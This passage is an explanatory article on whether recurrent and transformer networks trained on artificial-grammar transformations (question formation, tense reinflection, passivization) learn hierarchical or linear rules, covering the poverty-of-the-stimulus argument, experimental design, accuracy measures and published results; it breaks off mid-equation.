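# Hierarchical and Linear Rules in Sequence Models Trained on Syntactic Transformations

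## What are the hierarchical and linear rules, and why test networks on them?

When a neural network learns to turn statements into questions, its training examples may fit both a hierarchical rule, based on the grammatical structure of the sentence, and a linear rule, based only on the order of the words. The network could then get every training example right with either rule, so its success on those examples does not show which one it has learned. Since the 2000s, linguists and computer scientists have used this ambiguity to find out which kind of rule a network learns when its training data allow either.

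The sentence "my walrus does move" becomes the yes/no question "does my walrus move?" when the auxiliary (a helping verb, like "does", "can" or "will") moves to the front. Two rules give this result. MOVE-MAIN moves the auxiliary of the main clause, and MOVE-FIRST moves whichever auxiliary comes first in the sentence. When a sentence has only one auxiliary, both rules produce the same question.

The two rules give different questions for "my walrus who doesn't sing does move". MOVE-MAIN gives the grammatical "does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while MOVE-FIRST gives the ungrammatical "doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" MOVE-MAIN is a hierarchical rule because it refers to the structure of the sentence, and MOVE-FIRST is a linear rule because it refers only to word order.

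Tense reinflection, the other standard task, turns a past-tense sentence into a present-tense one. "My zebra swam" becomes "my zebra swims". The past form "swam" is the same for one zebra or many, so the verb in the input gives no help, and the choice between "swims" and "swim" has to come from a noun. But which noun? Under the hierarchical rule, AGREE-SUBJECT, the verb agrees with its subject. Under the linear rule, AGREE-RECENT, it agrees with the nearest noun before it. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", AGREE-SUBJECT gives "my zebra by the yaks swims" and AGREE-RECENT gives "my zebra by the yaks swim". (Make it a single yak and the rules agree again.)

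McCoy, Frank and Linzen used both tasks in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (2020) because a network that learns the hierarchical rule only for questions may do so because of some quirk of questions. Learning the hierarchical rule on both tasks is better evidence of a general bias towards hierarchical structure.

### Trees and positions

A clause is a group of words with a verb and, usually, that verb's subject. "My walrus does move" is a single clause. "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" has a main clause and a relative clause, "who doesn't sing", which describes the walrus and is inside the subject. Linguists draw this nesting as a syntax tree, where each branching point is a phrase and the words are at the ends of the branches.

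```
Sentence
├── Subject
│   ├── my walrus
│   └── Relative clause
│       ├── who
│       ├── doesn't     (first auxiliary)
│       └── sing
├── does                (main auxiliary)
└── move
```

The main auxiliary attaches directly to the top of the tree, while "doesn't" is two levels further down. So the short rule "take the auxiliary at the top of the tree" finds the main auxiliary however long the subject is.

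No fixed position identifies the auxiliary that must move. "Does" is the third word of "my walrus does move" and the sixth word of the longer sentence. It is the only auxiliary in the short sentence, the second in the longer one, and the third in "my walrus who doesn't see the newt who can't sing does move". Counting from the end of the sentence fails too. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) gives the example "the president who can smile will lead those who would sing", where the auxiliary that must move is "will", the second of three.

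The zebra sentence works the same way. Its subject is the whole phrase "my zebra by the yaks", and the head noun, "zebra", determines the phrase's number. "Yaks" belongs to a smaller phrase inside the subject, so it is further from the verb in the tree than "zebra" is, even though it is next to the verb in the word order.

### Why examples never settle the rule

Suppose someone shows you a blue triangle and calls it a blick. You might conclude that "blick" means triangle, or that it means any blue object. McCoy and colleagues use this example to introduce inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when the data fit both. A learner biased towards shape would choose the first meaning, and a learner biased towards color would choose the second.

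More blue triangles would not show which rule is right. A red triangle with the same label would rule out "blue object", but not "triangle that is red or blue". For any rule that fits a finite list of examples, there is another that fits the same list but gives a different answer on some example outside it. Every learner that goes beyond memorizing therefore has some inductive bias, and "bias" here is not a criticism. In the case of questions, MOVE-MAIN and MOVE-FIRST fit examples like "does my walrus move?" equally well, whether the learner sees ten of them or a million.

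### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky, the linguist, applied this reasoning to children in writings from the 1960s onwards. His argument from the poverty of the stimulus goes roughly as follows:

1. Nearly all the questions a child hears fit MOVE-MAIN and MOVE-FIRST alike. Questions that would decide the matter, such as "is the bird that is singing lonely?", are very rare.
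2. All children who learn English nevertheless end up with MOVE-MAIN.
3. When the input does not determine the rule, something in the learner must.
4. So children bring to language a bias towards rules stated over structure, and this bias is innate.

Researchers dispute how often children hear the questions that would decide between the two rules, but most of the debate has been about the conclusion. Chomsky claimed that the bias is part of grammar, but the premises, if true, show only that children have some bias. It could instead be a general habit of learning that favors structure.

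Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, including Chomsky, later restated the argument in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011). They list four things that shape the language a child acquires: innate factors specific to language, innate factors that also serve other kinds of learning, outside stimuli, and natural law. They treat the argument as a way to isolate what the language-specific factors contribute, and they would like to reduce that contribution to a minimum.

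They also insist on a full description of what speakers know, including meaning. "Can eagles that fly eat?" means "are eagles that fly able to eat?" It can't mean "do eagles that can fly eat?", although that is a sensible question. Speakers keep to the structural reading even when it makes less sense. In "was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?", they connect "was" with "kept", never with "lost". If a network that handles only strings of words learned just the word order of questions, it would know less than a child does.

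The best-known evidence about children comes from Crain and Nakayama's *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (1987), in which thirty children aged three to five asked questions of a Jabba the Hutt doll. An experimenter would say "ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy", and the child had to form the question. Each child got six such sentences, all with a relative clause inside the subject. A child using MOVE-FIRST would ask "is the boy that watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"

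None of the children made the linear error, though they had plenty of opportunity to, since 67 of their 168 responses were ungrammatical (62% of the younger group's responses and 20% of the older group's). In 39 of the 67 errors, the child produced an extra auxiliary, as in "is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" Another 15 were restarts, where the child broke off and asked a new question with a pronoun.

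The extra "is" makes the result somewhat harder to interpret. The children made another kind of linear error if they copied it from the relative clause, but not if they copied it from the main clause or simply put "is" at the front to signal a question. Nearly all the test sentences had "is" in both clauses, so we can't tell from the wording which they did. Crain and Nakayama ran a second experiment on the source of the extra word, and argued that the errors came from the difficulty of handling long sentences, not from a wrong rule.

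They also point out a problem with the idea that children start with MOVE-FIRST and later correct it. Adults seldom correct children's grammar, and children mostly ignore the corrections they get. Hearing a correct complex question might not make a child abandon MOVE-FIRST either, since the child could add a new rule for such questions and keep the old one.

### Rival explanations

In *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008) object that a child who never makes the linear error doesn't thereby show knowledge of structure, because simple neural networks avoid the same error using surface patterns in their input. For example, the ungrammatical question "is the bird that singing is lonely?" contains the word pair "that singing", which is unlikely in English. Reali and Christiansen (2005) showed that statistics over adjacent words are enough to tell the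 ungrammatical question from the grammatical one, without any rule about auxiliaries.

This explanation is fragile, though. *Transformational Networks* (Frank and Mathis, 2007) cites work by Kam and colleagues in which the word-pair method failed once the range of sentences was slightly wider.

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier argued that a learner with a general preference for simple grammars would arrive at a hierarchical one. Other researchers appeal to meaning. Steven Pinker suggested to Crain and Nakayama that relative clauses often carry information the speaker takes for granted, and that children might avoid moving words out of such clauses. That habit would produce the same questions as MOVE-MAIN on every sentence in Crain and Nakayama's study, and they conceded that their data could not exclude it. In a third experiment, they tested a different meaning-based account and found that the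 children's rule did not depend on the semantic properties of noun phrases.

### Why networks

Researchers can't control everything a child hears for five years, but they can do something close to it with other animals. Berwick and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dyer and Dickinson let novice bees forage only on a few sunny late afternoons. On their first heavily overcast morning, the bees still found the food, and their dances in the hive gave the right direction relative to a sun that they couldn't see and had never seen at that hour. The experiment had deliberately limited what the bees could learn from experience, so the bees themselves had to supply the missing knowledge.

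Neural networks allow the same design with sentences. The experimenter writes all the training data, leaves out every question that would decide between the rules, and then tests the network on those questions. Large language models do well on tests of grammar, but they can't serve this purpose directly. As Petty and Frank note, these models learn from vast amounts of text that may contain the deciding sentences, so their good grammar could come from the data or from a bias.

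In 2001, Lewis and Elman trained a network to predict the next word of a sentence, and its predictions appeared to follow sentence structure even in questions that were not in its training data. Frank and Mathis were unconvinced, because predicting the next word doesn't require knowledge of how a question relates to its statement, and Chomsky's argument is about that relation. They instead trained their network to turn statements into questions.

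McCoy and colleagues give another reason to test networks. Elman and others argued in the 1990s that a genome is unlikely to specify rules of grammar, so any innate bias must arise from how the brain's connections are laid out. If that is right, it makes sense to vary the layout of an artificial network and see which biases result.

A network that learned MOVE-MAIN without seeing examples that distinguish it from MOVE-FIRST would show that a learner can acquire the hierarchical rule without any built-in rule of grammar, but not that children learn it the same way. A network that learned MOVE-FIRST would give Chomsky's argument only limited support, since it would show only that this learner, trained on this data, lacks a bias toward the hierarchical rule. The bias it lacks might not be specific to grammar.

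### The networks in brief

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in or produces a sequence, here of words. Each word enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights determines what the network does with it. In many of the experiments, one part of the network, the encoder, reads the statement, and another, the decoder, writes the question word by word.

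A recurrent network reads one word at a time. After each word it updates its hidden state, a vector that represents the sentence so far. In the basic version, the decoder receives only the encoder's final hidden state, so that vector must contain all the information about the sentence that the decoder needs.

Attention removes the bottleneck. Before producing output word *i*, the network computes a weight α<sub>i</sub>[j] for every position *j* in the input, and the decoder receives the weighted sum

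c<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>i</sub>[j] E<sub>j</sub>

where E<sub>j</sub> is the encoder's hidden state at position *j*. If the weight at "does" is large, "does" has a large influence on the next word of the question. (These attention weights are computed afresh for each sentence, unlike the weights that training adjusts.)

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, uses attention to update each word's vector with information from other words, instead of carrying a hidden state from word to word. It typically receives word order as a position signal added to each word. Each round of updating is a layer, whose output is the input to the next layer, and a deeper network has more layers. Neither the standard recurrent network nor the standard transformer has a syntax tree built in, so if either learns a hierarchical rule from plain sentences, it has inferred the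 relevant structure from strings of words.

In each training step, the network produces outputs for a small batch of examples. An algorithm then compares these with the correct outputs and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A full training run can take many thousands of steps.

A number called the random seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples. McCoy and colleagues found that networks that differed only in their seed could vary considerably in how they treated the deciding questions, so they trained 100 copies of each design and reported the median.

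## How do the experiments reveal which rule a network has learned?

McCoy and colleagues built datasets of artificial sentences for questions and tense, which many later studies reuse. A program generates each sentence from a context-free grammar, a list of rules for expanding a phrase into smaller phrases and finally into words. One rule might expand a noun phrase into "my" plus a noun, and another might add a relative clause after the noun. The program chooses randomly among the rules that apply, according to the probability assigned to each. The vocabulary has 68 words.

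In the question data, every verb has its own auxiliary ("my walrus does move", never "my walrus moves"). *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) explains that this reduces question formation to choosing which auxiliary to put at the front. The network never has to add a "does" that the statement lacked.

The last word of the input determines the task. For "your zebra does read . QUEST", the correct output is "does your zebra read?" For "your zebra does read . DECL", the correct output is the unchanged statement. This copying task makes up about half of the 100,000 training examples.

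The grammar produces three types of sentence, and the design depends on where each type appears.

| Sentence type | Example | Copied (DECL) | Turned into a question (QUEST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relative clause | the newts do see my yak | In training | In training |
| Relative clause on the object | the newts do see my yak who does fly | In training | In training |
| Relative clause on the subject | the newts who don't fly do see my yak | In training | Only in the generalization set |

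Sentences with a relative clause on the subject are the ones on which MOVE-MAIN and MOVE-FIRST disagree. During training the network copies many of them, but it never turns one into a question. So the generalization set, which has 10,000 such questions to form, doesn't confront the network with an unfamiliar kind of sentence. It asks for a familiar operation on a familiar kind of sentence, in a combination that training left out. (The copied sentences turn out to affect which rule the network learns, too.)

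The sentence in the middle row of the table, "The newts do see my yak who does fly", has two auxiliaries, and the one that moves is both the first and the main one. Without such examples, a network could fit the training data with the rule "move the only auxiliary", which doesn't apply when there are two.

Tense reinflection uses the same setup, with PAST as the instruction to copy the sentence and PRESENT as the instruction to change its tense. The training set may include changing "my zebra by the yak swam" to "my zebra by the yak swims", where both rules give the same output. It includes "my zebra by the yaks swam" only as a sentence to copy. Changing that sentence to the present tense is part of the generalization set.

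McCoy and colleagues also made a validation set and an in-distribution test set of 10,000 examples each, with the same mixture as the training data. To decide when to stop training, they checked each network on the validation set after every 1,000 batches of five examples. They stopped once the network had trained for at least 30,000 batches and three checks in a row had shown no improvement. Both rules fit the validation set perfectly, so this procedure can't favor either rule.

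### What a network with each rule would score

A network that has learned MOVE-FIRST and applies it without mistakes scores 100% on the in-distribution test set, because the main auxiliary comes first in every sentence to be turned into a question. On the generalization set, it moves "does" in "my walrus that does laugh doesn't giggle" and produces "does my walrus that laugh doesn't giggle?" The correct question begins with "doesn't". The network makes the same error on all 10,000 examples, so it scores 0%. A network that applies MOVE-MAIN without mistakes scores 100% on both sets.

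The 0% figure depends on McCoy and colleagues leaving out every sentence whose two auxiliaries are identical. For example, both rules would turn "my walrus that does laugh does giggle" into a question starting with "does", so anyone who looked only at the first word would count the MOVE-FIRST question as correct. Crain and Nakayama's test sentences for children had this problem.

A second filter removes sentences in which one auxiliary is singular and the other plural. In "my walrus that the yaks do see doesn't giggle", a network could choose "doesn't" merely because "walrus" is singular and "do" is plural. The remaining sentences have pairs like "does" and "doesn't", or "do" and "don't", so a network can't use number to choose between them.

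A low score on the generalization set could also mean that the network cannot learn the hierarchical rule at all. McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding examples that distinguish the two rules to the training set, with answers that followed MOVE-MAIN in one version and MOVE-FIRST in another. A standard recurrent network learned to choose the right first word 100% of the time in both versions. In the matching experiment on tense, it chose the right main verb 91% of the time whichever rule the data supported. Its choice on ambiguous data is therefore a preference between two rules that it can learn about equally well.

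*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) extends the comparison between ambiguous and unambiguous data to real text from Wikipedia in English, German, Russian and Japanese. A parser, a program that works out the structure of sentences, first separates the unambiguous sentences, which support only the hierarchical generalization, from those that fit both the hierarchical and the linear one. One training corpus contains none of the unambiguous sentences, and a second corpus of the same size has some of them in place of ambiguous ones. Any difference between networks trained on the two corpora should come from those sentences. The control is looser than with an artificial grammar, because the parser or the sorting criteria can misclassify sentences.

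### Three measures of accuracy

McCoy and colleagues measure full-sentence accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct in every word, on the in-distribution test set. On the generalization set, this measure was nearly useless for telling the rules apart, because most networks rarely produced the exact question that either rule would produce. Instead, they cut sentences short, replaced a word with another of the same kind ("yak" for "walrus"), or turned a relative clause into a prepositional phrase.

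For questions, the experiments score only the first word of the output. First-word accuracy is the share of generated questions that begin with the auxiliary that MOVE-MAIN predicts. For most of the networks, over 98% of outputs began with either the main auxiliary or the first one, so a first-word accuracy of 5% can be read as about 95% agreement with MOVE-FIRST.

For tense, the measure is main-verb accuracy, the share of reinflected sentences whose main verb has the form AGREE-SUBJECT predicts. An output counts only if it has the right sequence of parts of speech, since otherwise it may be unclear which word is the main verb. The other words can differ from those in the input, so the measure is a fair test of agreement but not of copying. For example, if the input is "my walrus by the peacocks visited the yak", the output "some raven near your orangutans visits some quail" counts as correct,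 according to the definitions on the study's results website, *rnn hierarchical biases*.

An incorrect main verb isn't necessarily the one AGREE-RECENT predicts, because the network may have picked a different verb altogether. McCoy and colleagues found that their networks chose the right verb, in either its singular or plural form, at least 87% of the time, so most of the errors were errors of agreement.

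Both measures are informative only for a network that has learned the task. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) trained one recurrent design that got only 23% of ordinary German test sentences right but put 99% of its probability on the MOVE-MAIN auxiliary in the generalization set. It would be odd to say that this network had learned a rule for forming questions. DuSell and Cotterell include a network in their main comparison only if it reaches 90% on the in-distribution test set, while McCoy and colleagues required 50%.

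### What the first word leaves out

Forming a question takes two steps, putting an auxiliary at the front and deleting one from inside the sentence. A network can get the first step right and the second wrong. In the documentation of their code, *rnn hierarchical biases*, McCoy and colleagues sort outputs by both steps. The network may front the first auxiliary, the second, or one that wasn't in the input, and it may delete the first, the second, or neither, which makes nine combinations. Here are four of them for "my walrus that does laugh doesn't giggle".

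| Output | Auxiliary deleted | First word | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't my walrus that does laugh giggle? | Second | Right | Right |
| doesn't my walrus that laugh doesn't giggle? | First | Right | Wrong |
| doesn't my walrus that does laugh doesn't giggle? | None | Right | Wrong |
| does my walrus that laugh doesn't giggle? | First | Wrong | Wrong |

The first output follows MOVE-MAIN and the last follows MOVE-FIRST. The two in between follow neither rule, but they get full credit under first-word accuracy, as does an output that breaks off after a few words.

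A network can also get the first word right without using a hierarchical rule. The rule "front the first auxiliary that doesn't come straight after 'who' or 'that'" refers only to word order, but it fits every question in the training data, where relative clauses modify only objects. It also picks the right auxiliary for "my walrus that does laugh doesn't giggle". It fails on "my walrus that the yak does see doesn't giggle", because there "does" comes after "yak". McCoy and colleagues report first-word accuracy separately for the two kinds of relative clause on their results website, so reliance on this shortcut would produce a gap between the two scores, whereas a single overall score would look like a mild preference for MOVE-MAIN.

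In the early experiments, networks that got the first word right nearly always got the rest of the sentence wrong. McCoy and colleagues found full-sentence accuracy close to 0% on the generalization set for every design except one, including designs with high first-word accuracy. Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) found the same in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, where networks trained only on the transformation data stayed at or near 0% throughout training. They also counted how often these networks used the linear rule instead. That share and the share with the correct first auxiliary added up to almost exactly 100%, which is good evidence about which auxiliary the networks chose but little evidence about the rest of the question they produced.

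### Probability in place of a single output

All of these scores come from one output per sentence, usually produced by greedy decoding, which picks the network's most probable next word at each step. If the correct first word is "doesn't", a network that gives it a probability of 51% and "does" 49% is scored as correct, just like one that gives "doesn't" 99%. A network that gives the correct first word only a slightly higher probability on every sentence therefore has a first-word accuracy of 100%, although it has hardly any preference.

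DuSell and Cotterell measure the probability itself. For a network *M* and a dataset *D* of inputs *x* with their correct outputs *y*, they define expected full accuracy as

FA(*M*, *D*) = (1 / |*D*|) Σ<sub>(x, y) ∈ D</sub> p<sub>M</sub>(*y* | *x*)

where |*D*| is the number of examples and p<sub>M</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the network generates exactly *y* when it receives *x*. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual words, each given the input and the words before it. FA is the average over the dataset, or in other words the share of correct outputs one would expect if the network chose each word at random according to its own probabilities. DuSell and Cotterell point out that this is closer to how people use language models today. A perfect score of 1 is possible, since each input has just one correct output.

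The experiments compute the score twice for the generalization set, once with the MOVE-MAIN questions as *y* and once with the MOVE-FIRST questions. The two scores needn't add up to 1, and the remainder is the probability of outputs that follow neither rule. The experiments also score the first word twice, once for each rule.

An ordinary transformer leans towards the hierarchical rule when judged by the first word of the question, but towards the linear rule when judged by the complete question. DuSell and Cotterell trained five copies, which averaged 99.9% on the in-distribution test set. On the generalization set, the copies gave an average probability of 64.5% to the first word that the hierarchical rule, MOVE-MAIN, requires and 35.5% to the one that the linear rule, MOVE-FIRST, requires. But they gave only 0.5% to the complete MOVE-MAIN question and 11.2% to the complete MOVE-FIRST question.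 About 88% of the probability went to questions that neither rule produces.

It's hard to say that this transformer has learned either rule. Its first-word accuracy of around 65% is also unreliable, since the standard deviation across the five copies was 25 percentage points. A reader who saw only that accuracy figure would have missed nearly all of this.

The new measure also has drawbacks. It multiplies the probabilities of the words, so a network that gives each word of a ten-word question a 90% probability scores about 35% for the whole question, although greedy decoding would produce it perfectly. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the older ones, even where DuSell and Cotterell list both in the same table.

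Another measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the hierarchical and the linear score, which is positive when the network gives the hierarchical output a higher probability. It can be large even when the network almost never produces either output. For German questions, the ordinary transformer's full-sentence scores both round to zero, but the average log ratio of 6.5 means that it gave the hierarchical question several hundred times the probability of the linear one.

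### More tasks

Two tasks in one language are a narrow basis for claims about a general bias, so later researchers added others. Mueller and colleagues created a German version of question formation. In German, "not" is a separate word that stays behind when the verb moves, so pairs like "does" and "doesn't" can't distinguish the rules, and they used two different verbs instead, "können" (can) and "haben" (have). In "dein Rabe, der gegessen hat, kann feiern" ("your raven, who has eaten, can celebrate"), MOVE-MAIN fronts "kann" and MOVE-FIRST fronts "hat".

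The other task, passivization, turns active sentences into passive ones. "Your quails amused some vulture" becomes "some vulture was amused by your quails". The hierarchical rule, MOVE-OBJECT, moves the object to the front, and the linear rule, MOVE-SECOND, moves the second noun phrase there. The rules disagree when a prepositional phrase follows the subject. For "her yak by her zebras amused her newt", MOVE-OBJECT gives "her newt was amused by her yak by her zebras", and MOVE-SECOND gives "her zebras were amused by her yak". During training, as with questions, the network copies sentences of this type but never transforms them.

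The partial measure here is object-noun accuracy, which checks whether the second word of the output is the right noun. It has a small flaw, because the data include sentences in which the second noun and the object are the same word. Both rules count as correct on those sentences, so their scores can add up to more than 100%.

Ahuja and colleagues simplified tense reinflection into a simple agreement task, which has no past-tense input, copying or instruction word. The network trains on 50,000 present-tense sentences. At test time it receives the beginning of a sentence, such as "my zebra by the yaks", and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to "swims" and "swim". The score is the share of cases in which the correct form is more probable. Errors such as truncating the sentence or swapping nouns can't affect the score, but guessing would score 50%, and a 51% preference for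 the correct form counts as much as a 99% one.

DuSell and Cotterell's figures for the ordinary transformer show how much the gap between partial and full accuracy depends on the task. Each figure is accuracy on the generalization set, averaged over five copies of the model. In this variant of the tense task, every verb has a form of "do", so "some newts did smile" becomes "some newts do smile".

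| Task | Partial, hierarchical | Partial, linear | Full sentence, hierarchical | Full sentence, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 64.5% | 35.5% | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| German questions | 86.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tense with "do" | 14.5% | 85.4% | 14.5% | 85.2% |
| English passivization | 52.6% | 19.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| German passivization | 99.7% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On tense reinflection, the partial and full scores are practically the same, probably because the output keeps the input's word order and the network only has to change the verb forms. Its complete sentences follow AGREE-RECENT most of the time and AGREE-SUBJECT the rest, so main-verb accuracy is a good guide to the rule on this task. On questions and passives, the network must rearrange a type of sentence that it has only ever copied, and it almost never finishes without a mistake. Some networks with a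 built-in stack get more full sentences right on these two tasks, but an ordinary transformer's high partial score there shows only that it usually gets one word right.

### The fault in German passivization

DuSell and Cotterell argue that the apparent hierarchical preference in the last row of the table, the strongest of all, may be spurious. German marks the role of a noun phrase by its case, which changes the form of the words. In the training examples for the transformation, the second noun phrase is always a direct object, so it is in the accusative. In the generalization set, it follows a preposition and is in the dative, like "meinen Dinosauriern" in "unsere Papageie bei meinen Dinosauriern bedauerten unsere Esel" ("our parrots near my dinosaurs pitied our donkeys").

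To apply MOVE-SECOND here, the network would have to turn a dative phrase into a subject, which it never did in training. The training data were supposed to support both rules equally, but the noun phrases that MOVE-SECOND selects in the test look different from those it selected in training. A network could skip the dinosaurs because of their case and move the donkeys instead, without identifying which phrase is the object.

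The task also had smaller problems. Forms such as "den Löwen" can be accusative singular or dative plural, so some sentences had two possible passives. Some of the supposedly correct answers contained grammatical errors, with "der Löwen" for "der Löwe" (the lion) and "der Raben" for "der Rabe" (the raven). DuSell and Cotterell corrected these errors for their own runs but left the task out of their main results, because the corrections don't remove the difference in case.

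In earlier work, Mueller and colleagues found that a recurrent network moved the right noun in 44% of German passives but only 5% of English ones, and they took the higher German scores as support for the idea that case marking helps networks learn hierarchical rules. The fault, a mismatch between accusative and dative, could also produce the difference in passives. It can't explain why the same network did better on German questions than English ones (33% against 11%), because the questions don't involve the faulty data. The mismatch also doesn't force a network to choose the object, since Mueller and colleagues' transformer, trained from scratch on the uncorrected task, moved the right noun only 7% of the time.

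## Which rule do recurrent and tree-structured networks learn?

In 2007, Frank and Mathis trained a simple recurrent network to form questions, and it didn't clearly learn either rule. The network was a basic design from 1990 with a hidden state of 100 numbers. To see whether it could transform sequences, they first trained it to copy or reverse strings of up to eight letters. It handled new strings very well, but reversing a string doesn't require knowledge of structure.

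Frank and Mathis then trained a network of the same design on 100,000 short sentences, about 8% of which had a relative clause. During training, the network copied half of the sentences and turned the other half into questions, but it never formed a question from a statement with a relative clause on the subject. On familiar types of sentence, its only mistakes were to replace a word with another of the same class. On the withheld type, it never produced the right question, even when such replacements were disregarded. Most of its outputs were well-formed questions of a type it had practised, and they were often as long as the input or shared a few consecutive words with it. Frank and Mathis suspected that the network had learned a fixed set of output patterns, which could be hiding whatever rule it had learned.

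So they looked at the first word alone, in an early form of first-word accuracy. On 161 sentences like "a boy who can love some lizards must cough", the network gave the correct auxiliary an average probability of 0.45. This average is misleading because the probability was close to zero whenever the correct auxiliary was "can". The network also did badly on sentences like "a boy who loves some lizards can cough", where MOVE-MAIN and MOVE-FIRST both select "can" because it is the only auxiliary.

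Under either rule, success should not depend on which auxiliary is in the sentence. Frank and Mathis concluded that the network had learned something about structure but couldn't disregard irrelevant details, such as which auxiliary was in the relative clause. In their view, this result did not refute Chomsky's argument, which is about how learners come to disregard such details.

### Agreement as a clue to structure

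In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) extended the experiment to newer networks and trained many more copies. They used three types of recurrent unit, the component that updates the hidden state after each word. A simple recurrent network (SRN) recomputes the whole state from the old state and the new word. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory unit (LSTM) also have gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to let in. They trained each type with and without attention, for a total of six architectures.

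They trained 100 copies of each architecture on each of two artificial languages, 1,200 networks in all. One language used the auxiliaries "can", "could", "will" and "would", which have the same form with any subject. The other used "do", "don't", "does" and "doesn't", which agree with the subject. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high_five your peacocks", the main auxiliary is the plural "do" because it agrees with "walruses", although "newt" is closer. Copying such sentences during training gives a network evidence that words far apart can depend on each other, but no evidence about how to form the withheld questions.

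Only the GRU with attention showed a strong preference for the main auxiliary. The GRU without attention chose the first auxiliary nearly 100% of the time, and so did most LSTMs, with or without attention. However, one LSTM with attention got almost every first word right. The SRNs had little preference for either auxiliary and often produced one that wasn't in the input.

All six architectures chose the main auxiliary more often in the language with agreement. This is good evidence that agreement helped the GRUs and LSTMs, which nearly always chose an auxiliary from the input. It is weaker evidence for the SRNs. In the test sentences with agreement, both auxiliaries agreed with the subject and were never the same word, so a network using only the subject's number could choose at random between two auxiliaries, rather than among four as in the other language.

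McCoy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the main auxiliary, the fourth word and the subject noun from the encoder's final hidden state. The subject noun was always the second word, so a network could find it by structure or by position. The classifiers recovered all three well from the LSTMs and the GRU without attention. From the GRU with attention, they recovered the main auxiliary but did badly on the other two. So the networks that moved the first auxiliary had information about which auxiliary was the main one, but still moved the wrong word. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the GRU with attention generalized better because it ignored linear information. This explanation fits the difficulty that Frank and Mathis had described.

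The GRU with attention did much worse on complete questions, getting only about 3% of the withheld ones exactly right. In 24% of its outputs, it correctly put the second auxiliary at the front but deleted the first, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim". In another 21%, it put the second auxiliary at the front and deleted nothing. Crain and Nakayama's children often made the error of deleting nothing, but they never deleted the first auxiliary, and it is hard to see how a learner with a hierarchical rule would delete an auxiliary from the relative clause.

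The strong form of Chomsky's argument is that children need an innate constraint that excludes linear rules. The GRU had no such constraint and still tended to choose the right auxiliary, so McCoy and colleagues concluded that cues in the language, together with whatever biases the network had, might be enough. They left open the weaker claim that a learner needs some bias towards structure.

### Nine recurrent networks and two tasks

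In the larger 2020 study, McCoy and colleagues distinguished two kinds of attention. With location-based attention, which the 2018 networks had, the decoder uses its own previous state to choose which input positions to attend to, regardless of what is at those positions. With content-based attention, it also uses the encoder's hidden state at each position. The study combined each of three recurrent units with location-based attention, content-based attention or no attention, for nine combinations in all. Each figure below is the median of 100 copies.

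| Recurrent unit | Attention | Questions, in-distribution test | Questions, first-word accuracy | Tense, in-distribution test | Tense, main-verb accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | None | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| SRN | Location | 93% | 43% | 100% | 0% |
| SRN | Content | 100% | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GRU | None | 88% | 1% | 90% | 4% |
| GRU | Location | 77% | 78% | 81% | 0% |
| GRU | Content | 100% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
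| LSTM | None | 94% | 2% | 96% | 4% |
| LSTM | Location | 98% | 5% | 98% | 0% |
| LSTM | Content | 100% | 1% | 100% | 0% |

The test columns show full-sentence accuracy. The SRN without attention failed on ordinary sentences, mostly because it confused words of the same part of speech, so its behavior on the generalization set is weak evidence of which rule it learned.

Two networks, the GRU with location-based attention and the SRN with content-based attention, preferred MOVE-MAIN. Switching from location-based to content-based attention, a change with no obvious connection to grammar, raised the SRN's first-word accuracy from 43% to 64% but lowered the GRU's from 78% to 17%.

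The GRU with location-based attention had the stronger of the two preferences, but it got 77% of ordinary test sentences right, the lowest score among the eight networks that learned the task. It would miss the 90% that DuSell and Cotterell later required, which would leave the SRN's weaker preference of 64% as the best result.

On tense reinflection, the two networks that had favored MOVE-MAIN followed AGREE-RECENT, as did all the others. The eight networks that learned the task produced the right main verb at most 4% of the time.

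McCoy and colleagues added the second task for cases like this. They attributed a hierarchical bias to a network only if it preferred the hierarchical rule on both tasks, since a preference on questions alone might come from something else, such as short word sequences that are common in the question data. They concluded that a general preference for hierarchical structure hadn't produced the MOVE-MAIN results, but they didn't claim to know which bias had.

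However, the two datasets differ in more than the transformation. The question data contain statements like "my walrus by the yaks does read", where the auxiliary agrees with "walrus" rather than the nearer "yaks". The tense data can't contain such sentences in the present tense, because they would reveal that AGREE-SUBJECT is the right rule. A network with a weak hierarchical bias might therefore learn MOVE-MAIN with the help of these agreement cues but learn AGREE-RECENT without them. The results count against a hierarchical bias strong enough to work without such cues, but they don't rule out a weaker one.

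### Bounded states and counting

GRUs and LSTMs do about equally well in most applications, so the gap between 78% and 5% with location-based attention was a surprise. To explain the gap, McCoy and colleagues examined how the two units store numbers.

An LSTM has a second vector besides its hidden state, the cell state *c*. After word *t*, each number in the cell state becomes

c<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>t</sub> c<sub>t−1</sub> + i<sub>t</sub> g<sub>t</sub>

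where f<sub>t</sub> and i<sub>t</sub> are gates and g<sub>t</sub> is new information between −1 and 1. If both gates are at 1 and g<sub>t</sub> is 1, the number goes up by one with each word, without limit. The hidden state of a GRU changes according to

h<sub>t</sub> = z<sub>t</sub> h<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − z<sub>t</sub>) h̃<sub>t</sub>

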